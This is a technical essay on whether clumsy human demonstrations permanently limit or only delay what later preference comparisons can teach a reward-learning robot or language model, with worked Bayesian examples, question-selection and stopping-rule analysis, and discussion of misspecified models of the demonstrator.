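# Whether imperfect demonstrations limit what later preference feedback can teach

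## How demonstrations and comparisons are combined to teach a goal

People can often recognise good behaviour in a machine without being able to write down a formula for it. A common way to teach the machine what they want is to first show it how to do the task. The machine then makes two or more attempts, and the person says which is best. Roboticists use this method to train robot arms and simulated vehicles, and AI companies use a version of it to train chatbots. The person's examples are often worse than the behaviour they want, which raises the question of whether bad examples limit what the later choices can teach or only slow the teaching.

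Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) give a simple example of the method in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They asked 15 people to teach a Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints, to bring its gripper as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and keeping the gripper low. Each person first demonstrated the task by steering the robot from a keyboard, and many struggled. "I had a hard time controlling the robot," one of them commented. In an account from the Stanford AI Lab, even a demonstration by a user with long experience of controlling robots was choppy and stopped short of the goal. After one demonstration, the robot proposed 15 pairs of movements, and the person picked the better movement in each pair. Typically, neither movement did the task properly, but one ended much nearer the goal, and the person could pick it without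 any skill at steering the robot.

### Rewards, policies and choices

A trajectory is the sequence of situations a robot passes through in a complete run, along with the actions it takes in them. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person (or another model) doing the task. A preference comparison is a question about which of two or more behaviours shown is best. The robot uses demonstrations and comparisons to learn a reward function, which scores behaviours by how good they are. To act, it also needs a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a high reward.

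In the arm study, the reward for a trajectory ξ was R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists three measurements and w lists their weights. The measurements were the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the block. The researchers supplied the measurements, and the robot had to learn the weights from a person. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a collision would have different weights from someone who mainly wants the gripper to reach the goal.

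A robot can learn from a demonstration in two ways. Imitation learning adjusts the robot's policy until it acts as the demonstrator did, without trying to infer the demonstrator's goal. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that a pure imitator cannot do much better than the human it copies. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour sensible. The robot can then look for other behaviour that scores well under that reward, and may find a smoother path than any the human demonstrators took.

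Inferring the goal from demonstrations requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption is that the probability of a demonstration ξ rises exponentially with its reward R(ξ), so P(ξ) is proportional to exp(β R(ξ)). The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the learner assumes demonstrations follow the true reward. At β = 0 the learner treats a demonstration as random and learns nothing from it, while at a very high β it treats every wobble as intended.

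Applied to a choice between two options, the same assumption gives the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that a person picks behaviour A over behaviour B is

P(A over B) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

With β = 1, a person comparing two behaviours of equal reward chooses each half the time. If one behaviour's reward is higher by one point, the person chooses it 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for two points and more than 99% for five. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every behaviour's reward doesn't change the predictions. The robot learns by raising its confidence in reward functions that make the person's actual answers likely. The coefficient for comparisons can differ from the one for demonstrations, as it does in the model Palan and colleagues used, to allow for someone who demonstrates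 poorly with a keyboard but judges behaviours well.

### Why use both

A comparison is easier to get right than a demonstration, but it gives the learner very little information. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit at one bit per two-way question, which is enough to halve the number of candidate reward functions. If 1,024 reward functions are equally likely at the start, finding the true one takes at least ten well-chosen questions with correct answers. Errors raise that number because an answer from someone who picks the better option 88% of the time carries a little under half a bit. A poor question may yield almost no information, as in the paper's example of a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person answering comparisons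 supplies only a few hundred bits an hour.

A single demonstration can convey far more than a single comparison. If the demonstrator is flawless, the demonstrated trajectory ranks at least as high as every other trajectory from the same starting point, whereas a comparison ranks only one pair. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of feedback in a small grid world in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest range of reward functions still possible. But they proved that with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the range strictly further, because demonstrations only reveal which behaviour is best, while comparisons can also rank two mediocre movements or two bad ones. Both results assume a teacher who makes no mistakes. In a case like the arm's, where most of the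 clumsiness comes from using the keyboard, that assumption overstates the value of demonstrations more than that of comparisons.

Even with a better controller, some demonstrations would be flawed, because people sometimes want a machine to behave differently from how they behave themselves. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred an autonomous car that drove more timidly than they did. This difference does less harm in comparisons, because the person judges the machine's behaviour directly.

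Answering comparisons also takes less physical effort than correcting a robot by hand, though perhaps not less mental effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared the workload ratings of 12 people who answered comparisons with those of 12 others who corrected a robot by moving its arm. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the hand guidance, but overall workload did not differ significantly. The questions can sometimes be unclear too, and one participant in the arm study found it "tricky" to tell what was being asked.

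Together, these properties suggest using demonstrations first, to identify the goal roughly, and comparisons afterwards, to refine it. DemPref, the program used in the arm study, works this way.

### A lasting limit or a delay

To tell whether poor demonstrations permanently limit a learner or only delay it, we can imagine two copies of the learner, taught by the same person. The first starts from poor demonstrations, and the second from good ones or none. Both then learn from the same kind of preference feedback, and we judge their behavior by the person's true reward. The limit is permanent if the first copy stays behind however many preference comparisons it receives, but if it catches up after enough of them, the demonstrations only delayed it.

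Let V(n) be the true reward of the behaviour learned after n comparisons when training begins from the poor start, and let U(n) be the same quantity for the other start. If the poor start imposes a lasting limit, the gap U(n) − V(n) stays above some positive amount no matter how large n becomes. If it only causes a delay, the gap shrinks towards zero as n grows.

If an experiment stops after 15 comparisons, its final score alone isn't enough to tell a lasting limit from a delay, because either could leave a gap at that point. Knowing whether the gap was still closing helps, and knowing what caused it helps more. Even a delay can be a practical problem. The robot in the arm study needed about 45 seconds to compute each question, so a thousand more questions would have added more than 12 hours of waiting.

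Some permanent shortfalls are not caused by poor demonstrations. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can be consistent with several reward functions, because nothing that can happen there would distinguish them. A robot trained in one kitchen may therefore learn a reward function that is wrong for the next kitchen, even after perfect demonstrations and unlimited comparisons. The definition needs the second copy of the learner because a shortfall that both copies share is not evidence that the demonstrations caused it.

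### Four places where demonstrations can constrain later learning

A learner's demonstration prior is what it has inferred from demonstrations before it sees any comparisons. In the arm study, this was a probability distribution over possible reward weights. In an example from Merker and colleagues, someone shows a robot how to carry coffee safely past a laptop but takes little care to keep the mug away from a bystander. The robot ends up with a sound belief about the laptop on the table and a misleading one about the bystander. It must then use its early questions to correct the misleading belief before it can make progress. This only delays learning, provided that the learner has a roughly correct model of how people produce demonstrations. A mismatch between what the learner assumes about the person and what is true is called misspecification. One example is a rationality coefficient set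 so high that the robot treats an accidental slip as a preference.

Robots of this kind pick the comparison whose answer should reduce their uncertainty most, which they calculate from their current belief. Suppose a robot's belief is firmly, and wrongly, that distance from the bystander does not matter. For two movements that differ only in that distance, the robot predicts that both answers are equally likely, whatever the other weights are. It therefore rates the question as uninformative, even though the answer would expose the mistake. Merker and colleagues counter this by deliberately making the belief uncertain about whatever the demonstrator neglected, so that the robot asks about it.

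A person can only judge behaviour that the machine produces. In the Atari system of Ibarz and colleagues, the policy first learned to imitate human play, and a judge then compared clips of its games, each about 1.7 seconds long. The imitation was meant to help, because a policy that starts from random play varies so little that the judge can give hardly any useful feedback. But a policy that imitates a player who never enters a certain room may seldom enter it either, and then comparisons can't show what the room is worth. This is a problem of coverage, which is how much probability the starting policy gives to good behaviours, and therefore how often a person sees and judges them. The robot arm was less limited by coverage because it computed its proposals by searching over possible movements instead of relying on an imitation to produce them.

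Some training methods penalise the learner for departing from the demonstrated behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues kept the human games in the learner's memory throughout training and added a term that pushed the estimated value of the demonstrator's actions above that of the alternatives by a set margin. This helped where the demonstrator played well but worked against the preference feedback where the demonstrator blundered. More comparisons do not automatically weaken such a penalty, because its designer sets its strength. It is therefore a more likely source of a lasting limit than a prior belief, which loses influence as comparisons accumulate.

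### The language-model version

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, go through a similar sequence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it for InstructGPT, a family of models from OpenAI. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine model-written answers, and the team used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to those rankings. The judgments were noisy, with two contractors agreeing on about 73% of comparisons. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

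Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers bases the reward on an automatic test, such as whether a sum is correct, instead of human preferences.

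InstructGPT raises broadly the same question as the arm study, which is whether later judgments can correct the faults of imperfect examples. In the arm study, the demonstrations and the later comparisons both updated a single belief about the reward. In InstructGPT, the demonstrations train the policy, while the comparisons train a separate reward model. The demonstrations still affect the reward model somewhat, because it starts as a copy of the fine-tuned network with its last layer removed, but its training doesn't assume that a contractor's answer is the best one available. The Atari system falls between the two. It used demonstrations to train the initial policy, and in some runs it also used them to train the reward model, by labelling clips of human play as better than the machine's early attempts.

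Badly written demonstrations affect InstructGPT mainly by shaping which answers it tries and is penalised for moving away from, rather than by teaching its reward model that people like bad writing. Most of the answers that contractors ranked came from models fine-tuned to imitate demonstrations, so the imitation stage largely determined what they could choose from. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty then kept the new policy close to the fine-tuned model, known as the reference policy, by penalising differences between their probabilities. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that the ideal policy under this penalty can only shift probability among answers that the reference policy could already give. However, some developers now omit the penalty, including in the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

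## What Bayes' rule says about a prior learned from demonstrations

Bayes' rule is a method for revising beliefs when evidence arrives. The learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. DemPref, the program in the robot-arm study, does this first with the demonstrations and then with each answer. Later answers can outweigh a clumsy demonstration, so a bad prior normally only delays learning. But some ways of choosing questions make the delay much longer, and a rule for when to stop asking can make the error permanent.

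### From demonstrations to a belief

DemPref has to learn the weights w in the reward w · Φ(ξ). Palan and colleagues restrict w to the unit ball, which contains every list of weights whose squares add up to at most one. Before any demonstration, they treat all points in the ball as equally likely. Each demonstration then multiplies the belief in w by exp(β w · Φ(ξ)), so after several demonstrations the belief is

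b₀(w) ∝ exp(β w · S)

where S is the sum of Φ(ξ) over the demonstrations. The belief is highest for weights that point the same way as S and lowest for weights that point the opposite way. The ratio between the two is exp(2β|S|), where |S| is the length of S. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons in most experiments. At 0.02, an S of length 10 makes the most favoured weights only 1.5 times as likely as the least favoured. It takes a length of about 173 to make them 1,024 times as likely.

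After each comparison, the robot updates the belief again:

new b(w) ∝ P(answer | question, w) × old b(w)

Here P is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person with weights w would give that answer. Exponentials are positive, so neither the demonstrations nor the answers can reduce the probability of any part of the ball to zero.

Bıyık and colleagues' formula for b₀ is not quite Bayes' rule, because it leaves out a normalising sum that depends on w. The probability of a demonstration is exp(β w · Φ(ξ)) divided by the sum of that expression over every trajectory the person could have shown. Suppose a person can demonstrate only two movements, which pass 3 cm and 10 cm from a vase, and picks the closer one. One candidate reward adds 0.1 points per centimetre of distance, and the other subtracts 0.1. With β = 1, the full formula favours the reward that penalises distance by 2 to 1, because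 the person passed up the movement farther from the vase. The shortened formula favours the reward for keeping away by 1.8 to 1, because it uses only the chosen distance, which is positive. Measuring each distance relative to the average of the available movements would fix this case, and would nearly fix the general one when β is small. Even uncorrected, the mistake leaves b₀ positive everywhere, so it can slow later learning from preferences but can't block it permanently.

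### How many comparisons a bad prior costs

Suppose only two reward functions are possible, one true and one wrong, and the robot starts with even odds. It then sees five clumsy demonstrations, each four times as probable under the wrong reward as under the true one. The odds against the true reward become 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1.

The person now answers comparisons on which the two rewards disagree, and gets 80% of them right. A right answer is four times as probable under the true reward (0.8 against 0.2), so it cancels one bad demonstration, while a wrong answer in effect adds one. On average each comparison cancels 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of a demonstration, so the robot needs about 8 comparisons (5 / 0.6) to get back to even odds. A robot that saw no demonstrations would have started at even odds, so the bad demonstrations only delay learning by about 8 comparisons.

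Fifty such demonstrations would put the odds at about 10³⁰ to 1, but the robot would still need only about 83 comparisons to recover, because the odds shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons, just as they grow exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

### When beliefs converge to the truth

The same recovery happens with far more than two hypotheses. In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that a Bayesian learner's belief concentrates around the truth as observations accumulate. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) gives a full proof and stresses the main limitation, that the guarantee can fail on a set of truths to which the prior gave zero probability. The theorem also assumes that the observations come independently from one source. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) spells out another assumption, that different hypotheses predict different observations.

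*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that if two agents begin with different priors and see the same evidence, their beliefs converge to one another. Under Doob's conditions, then, the gap between a learner with a poor start and a learner with a good one closes.

The exception for zero probability can be large. The same work gives the example of a prior that puts all its probability on the value zero. No evidence can change this prior, yet the theorem still holds trivially, because the prior gave every other value no probability. DemPref's belief avoids this problem. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) contrasts Doob's theorem with a stricter one that Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965. Schwartz's main condition is that the prior must give some probability to every neighbourhood of hypotheses whose predictions are close to those of the truth, and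 DemPref's belief also meets this condition.

A learner that assumes its demonstrator is flawless assigns zero probability to every reward function under which some other behaviour would have been better than the one it saw. If the demonstrator made even one mistake, the true reward function may be among them, and no number of later comparisons can raise its probability above zero.

Bad demonstrations can also leave a lasting limit when two rewards agree on every question the robot can ask. Each answer is then equally probable under both rewards, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however many questions the robot asks. For example, a robot that trains in a home with no pets might have to choose between a reward that protects pets and one that ignores them. Comparisons in that home can't distinguish the two, so the robot's belief about which is right depends on its demonstrations. If they happened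 to favour the wrong reward, the robot will still favour it when it moves to a home with a dog.

DemPref's questions also change from one to the next, so its evidence doesn't come from the single repeated source that Doob assumed. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) examines his theorem for observations that differ in this way and gives an example in which it fails. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) studies a learner that chooses which of several competing designs to measure in order to find the best one. Its belief about a design converges to the true quality if it keeps measuring that design indefinitely, but remains uncertain if it stops. A robot therefore has to keep asking about whatever it learned wrongly from its demonstrations.

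### How the robot chooses its questions

Palan and colleagues chose questions by volume removal, which picks the question whose answer should remove the most probability from the robot's belief before rescaling. In practice, this is a question whose possible answers all seem equally likely to the robot. If the robot predicts answers A and B with probabilities p and 1 − p, the score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which peaks at 0.5 when p is one half.

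Bıyık and colleagues proved that a useless question gets the highest volume removal score. If the robot shows the same movement twice, each answer has a probability of one half and the score is 0.5, but the answer reveals nothing. In the 1,024-to-1 example, the question that separates the two rewards scores only 0.32, because the robot can already predict the answer fairly well. A robot that maximised volume removal perfectly would therefore ask the useless question. A robot with an even prior would soon get stuck in the same way, so demonstrations don't cause the problem. Bıyık argues that volume removal works in practice because the search usually settles on a question that is only locally the best.

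Bıyık and colleagues replaced it with information gain:

information = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, and it reflects how hard the person finds the choice. Showing the same movement twice now scores 1 − 1 = 0.

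In the example, a robot at even odds expects to gain 0.28 bits from the question that separates the two rewards. At 1,024 to 1 against the true reward, it forecasts a gain of only about 0.0012 bits, because it expects the answer to confirm what it already believes. In fact, one answer raises the logarithm of the true reward's probability by about 1.2 bits on average, roughly a thousand times the forecast.

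If the robot had nothing else to ask about, it would still ask this question, since 0.0012 bits is more than zero. But if it is also learning another weight, an ordinary, continuous one, the nth question about that weight has an expected information of roughly 0.72/n bits, which takes about 600 questions to fall to 0.0012. The robot would ask all of those questions before it started to correct the mistake, even though eight comparisons could have corrected it.

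Representing the belief with samples can make this worse. DemPref estimates information from weights sampled from the belief, and *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for this kind of learning, also uses samples. With 100 samples, a reward with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it will be missing from all of them about nine times out of ten. The robot then estimates the question's information as exactly zero.

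DemPref also looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (Kujala, 2015) proves that, for smooth models, this greedy approach eventually makes the uncertainty near the true value as small as it can be. Because that result concerns the long run, it doesn't guarantee efficiency over the 15 questions that people answered in the arm study.

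Palan and colleagues also designed a variant that depends less on the prior. The person ranks the original demonstration and two new movements, and the favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. A poor demonstration is therefore removed from the questions once the person prefers another movement, but it still affects the belief.

### Whether demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues support DemPref's order with a theorem that collecting demonstrations first and then choosing questions yields at least as much information as the reverse. The order matters only because a robot that has seen the demonstrations can use them to choose its questions. A fixed set of evidence gives the same result in any order, because the robot combines it by multiplication. The proof splits the total information into what the demonstrations provide and what the answers add. The demonstrations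 provide the same amount in either order. For the answers, the proof assumes that questions chosen with knowledge of the demonstrations reveal at least as much as questions chosen without it.

That assumption is sound for a single question, and it would also be sound for a robot that planned the best possible sequence of questions. But DemPref picks one question at a time, and *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (2024) points out that such methods ignore the benefits of combining experiments.

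A small example shows how the inequality can fail. A person cares about either a robot's speed or its height, and wants either more or less of it, which gives four equally likely rewards. The robot can ask three questions:

- The topic question reveals whether the person cares about speed or height, and people answer it correctly 90% of the time.
- The speed question reveals whether a person who cares about speed wants more or less of it. People who care about height answer at random.
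- The height question does the same for height, and people who care about speed answer at random.

Without a demonstration, the topic question is worth 0.53 bits and the others 0.5 each. The robot asks about the topic, then asks the question that fits the answer, and gains 1.43 bits from the two answers. If the robot first sees a demonstration that makes speed slightly more likely, at 55%, the speed question is worth 0.55 bits. That is slightly more than the topic question, so the robot asks about speed first and then about the topic, and gains only 1.08 bits from the two answers. If it had chosen its questions before seeing the demonstration, two answers would have added 1.43 bits to what the demonstration provided.

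Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that greedy information gain lacks the mathematical property that would guarantee good sequences of questions. In their simulations, putting demonstrations first gave consistently better results, but the differences were small. That order seems a sensible default, though the proof doesn't establish it for the questions DemPref asks.

The theorem has a second weakness that matters more for bad demonstrations. Its measure of information is an average over all the outcomes possible under the learner's own model. If the robot's model assumes that each demonstration points to the true reward four times out of five, the expected information gain from five demonstrations is about 0.76 bits. But if all five point the wrong way, the true reward's probability falls from one half to about one in a thousand. Under the robot's model, this should happen once in 3,125 cases.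 If everyone struggles with the same keyboard, it could happen much more often, and the theorem's average would no longer describe what the robot learns.

### When the robot stops asking

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty for the time it takes a person to answer, measured on the same scale as information. The robot stops asking when even the best question is expected to provide less information than its penalty. This means a robot that is confident about the reward stops asking, whether or not it is right.

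The table applies this to the example with two rewards. Recovering from a misleading demonstration takes less than two extra comparisons, but the demonstration also cuts the expected value of asking to about a quarter once the robot is confident.

| Misleading demonstrations | Odds against the true reward | Comparisons needed for even odds, on average | Expected information from the next question, in bits |
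|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 5 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 6.7 | 0.0047 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 8.3 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | about a million to 1 | 16.7 | 0.0000011 |

Suppose the robot asks a question only if it expects the answer to provide more than 0.01 bits of information. After four misleading demonstrations, it asks nothing and keeps the wrong reward. After three, it starts asking, but one wrong answer is enough to make it stop, and it ends up with the wrong reward about 25% of the time. A robot that starts from even odds ends up with the wrong reward only 0.4% of the time.

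This limit is lasting because the robot won't ask more questions, even though the person may be willing to answer them and the belief could still recover. Removing the stopping rule, or requiring enough questions before it applies, would turn the limit back into a delay. Kujala studied dividing the expected information by the cost instead of subtracting the cost from it, which favours low-cost questions but never makes the robot stop.

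Bıyık and colleagues proved that their stopping rule is optimal, but the proof assumes that the robot's belief is correct on average and that the robot fixes its future questions in advance. In the example with speed and height, suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.55 bits. Before any demonstration, the best first question has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, so the robot stops without asking it. Yet the robot could have gained 1.43 bits, for a total penalty of 1.10, by asking two questions and choosing the second after hearing the first answer.

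### Allowing for the demonstrator's competence

DemPref treats each demonstration as independent evidence, so fifty bad ones take ten times as long to overcome as five. This assumption fits poorly when someone has misunderstood the task and makes the same mistake fifty times. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that allows for such mistakes.

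In their setting, a learner repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees a noisy numerical reward, which is more direct feedback than a preference comparison. The actions have true values θ, but the expert who provides the demonstrations relies on estimates ϑ, which differ from θ by random errors with standard deviation 1/λ. The expert picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β ϑₐ). Hao and colleagues call λ knowledgeability and β deliberateness, and the two together make up the expert's competence. An expert who knows which actions are good will still choose carelessly if β is low, and a low λ can lead even a careful expert to choose the wrong action.

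The learner can infer at most ϑ from the expert's choices, however many actions it watches. Suppose the learner's initial belief about each value is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is 1. Even if the learner inferred ϑ exactly, its estimate would move only halfway from zero to the expert's value, leaving a variance of one half. A mistaken expert can therefore delay the learner only by a limited amount, whereas in DemPref the delay grows with every bad demonstration.

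The learner uses Thompson sampling. At each step it draws one possible set of values from its current belief and takes the action that would be best if those values were true. Hao and colleagues measure its regret, which is the total reward it loses over T steps by not always taking the best action. Their bound has the form

regret ≤ √(T m [log m + ε log(K/ε)]) + C T ε

Here m is the expected size of a shortlist of actions, such as those the expert demonstrated, ε is the chance that the shortlist omits the best action, and C limits the range of rewards. With a competent expert, both m and ε are small. If we ignore ε, then with 20 actions and 1,000 steps, cutting the shortlist to 3 actions reduces the bound from about 245 to about 57. As β and λ grow without limit, the main term falls to zero.

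A weak expert's actions may be scattered over all the available ones, so the shortlist rules out few of them. But the usual bound on total loss when learning without demonstrations, of order √(T K log K), still holds whatever the expert's quality. This bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step falls towards zero. In this model, weak demonstrations give the learner less of a head start but don't impose a lasting limit. Bayes' rule automatically gives them less weight, because a low λ makes the learner's beliefs about θ depend less on what the expert did.

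The bound is an average over true values and demonstrations that the model generates, so it does not rule out a bad result in a particular case. It also requires the learner to know how competent the expert is. Hao and colleagues offer ways to estimate β from the demonstrations, but λ is much harder to estimate because one expert provides only one example of how far ϑ can be from θ. In their simulations, giving the learner wrong values of β or λ increased its regret, but it still did better than a learner that ignored the demonstrations.

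## Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

A learner using Bayes' rule weighs clumsy demonstrations correctly only if it has a correct model of how the person produced them. With a wrong model, it mistakes poor skill for evidence about what the person wants. Later comparisons can usually correct this error because the learner still assigns some probability to the true reward. They can't if the learner has ruled out the true reward, or if the same mistake also distorts how it interprets the comparisons.

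### Overrating the demonstrator

Suppose a person steers a robot arm from a keyboard, and the robot must learn whether the person likes smooth movements. A smooth movement scores 1 and a jerky one scores 0. The weight on smoothness is +2 if the person likes it and −2 if they dislike it, and the robot starts with even odds. With a rationality coefficient of 1, a person who dislikes smoothness makes a jerky movement 88% of the time, and a person who likes it does so 12% of the time. After one jerky demonstration, the odds are therefore 7.4 to 1 that the person dislikes smoothness.

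Suppose the keyboard is so awkward that the person's true coefficient is 0.1. A person who likes smoothness then makes a jerky movement 45% of the time, so the demonstration provides evidence of only 1.2 to 1. A robot that assumes a coefficient of 1 still counts it as 7.4 to 1, and a robot that assumes 5 counts it as about 22,000 to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises.

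If the person then compares smooth movements with jerky ones and answers correctly 88% of the time, the robot needs about 4 comparisons to cancel the effect of three jerky demonstrations when it assumes a coefficient of 1, and about 20 when it assumes a coefficient of 5. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the assumed coefficient, and the demonstrations limit later learning permanently only if the robot assumes the demonstrator is flawless.

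In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating the coefficient hurt the learned reward much more than underestimating it, and they recommend erring on the low side. They also offer a proof that a low coefficient is safe when the person is flawless, but the proof omits the denominator of the choice formula. When the denominator is included, another reward can make a perfect choice more probable than the true reward does. The simulations therefore support the advice better than the proof does.

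The usual formula can also count one habit many times, both within a demonstration and across several. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) states the standard assumption that a demonstrator's actions are independent of one another, given how good each action is. Someone who always pushes a joystick slightly to the left makes the same error at every step. If each step favours a wrong reward by only 1.1 to 1, a recording of 100 steps favours it by about 14,000 to 1, although every step reflects the same habit. Cancelling the evidence from 20 such recordings would take about 125 comparisons with answers that are right 88% of the time. Feedback can therefore still correct the error, but people may not be willing to answer that many comparisons.

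### Options the demonstrator did not have

To interpret a demonstration, a learner has to assume what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

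The robot arm can make the same mistake. Suppose the keyboard can produce only jerky movements, but the robot assumes a smooth one was available. With a coefficient of 1, each demonstration favours "dislikes smoothness" by 7.4 to 1, and three favour it by about 403 to 1. If the robot knew the smooth movement was unavailable, it would learn nothing from the demonstrations, because the demonstrator would produce a jerky movement under either reward.

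More demonstrations make this error worse, because a person with no smooth option makes a jerky movement every time. When a person with a true coefficient of 0.1 likes smoothness and can move either way, they make slightly more smooth movements than jerky ones, so the robot's overreactions eventually cancel out. Comparisons repair the error because the robot supplies both options and knows what they are. About four comparisons bring odds of 403 to 1 back to even. They would fail only if the person overlooked something in the movements, as the shopper overlooked the cheaper peanuts.

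Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds with patches of lava and measured how much reward a robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, but the average was 0.228 when the robot's list contained all the person's options plus a better one that the person lacked. When the list also left out some of the person's real options, the average was 2.059 and the worst case was 24.7.

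In one of the bad cases, the person had only two routes to choose from, both poor, and chose the one that crossed slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes and lava, when they wanted the opposite.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming the person had too many options rather than too few. If the assumed list includes at least two options the person really had, it usually contains something worse than their choice, which prevents a complete reversal of the inferred preferences. This doesn't help with the robot arm, where the person had only one option. Adding a smooth movement to the list makes it look as if they deliberately chose the worst option, the jerky one.

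They also proved that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same option from the real list as from the assumed one, and the robot is equally likely to assume too many options or too few. A bad controller violates both conditions, because it removes the option the person would have chosen and nearly always makes the real list shorter than the assumed one.

### Consistent mistakes

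The exponential formula treats mistakes as random slips, but people also make the same mistakes consistently. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, too optimistic, or convinced that they could control chance events. They found that a robot that assumed these demonstrators' mistakes were random could end up with a worse belief than it had before seeing any demonstrations. A robot that knew the type of mistake did better, even if it was wrong about its severity.

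If a robot has an exactly correct model of the demonstrator, it could learn more from some flawed demonstrators than from a perfect one. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a driver who plans well ahead behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake. This mistake reveals the preference, and it hinders learning only if the robot misinterprets it.

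A person can compare movements without having to plan one. These comparisons can still correct what the robot wrongly inferred from the demonstrations if the robot's model of how the person answers is roughly right.

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large one in the learned reward. In its example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are good when a hidden parameter θ is near 0, and high numbers when it is near 1. The robot's model of the person is correct except for one omission. When θ is near 0, the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval at the top of the range. The narrower the interval, the smaller the model's average error. But if the one recorded choice falls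 inside the interval, the robot concludes that θ is near 1 when it is near 0.

This is unlikely in practice, because the person would almost never choose a number from such a narrow interval. The result also concerns a robot that keeps only its single best estimate. If the robot kept a full belief, the recorded choice would favour θ near 1 by only about 2.7 to 1, and a few comparisons could reverse that.

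Hong and colleagues also found a condition that rules out such cases:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the person's actions differ from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. As a parameter rises, an action's probability can therefore rise and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise. The bound also assumes that the demonstrations would identify the true reward if the model were correct.

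The bound on the squared error is linear in D, so halving D cuts the guaranteed distance from the true parameters by about 30%. The bound is weak when c is small, which happens when different rewards lead to similar behaviour. Some ordinary tasks break the condition. For example, Hong and colleagues found that in a three-by-three grid, moving up was best for parameter values from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between.

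Hong and colleagues found no sudden jumps in error in their experiments. In grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they recorded 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the robot's model of the players from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the robot's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved. This is encouraging, but the robot had to learn only one number, and the "human" was an average of 10 people.

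### Demonstrators who are still learning

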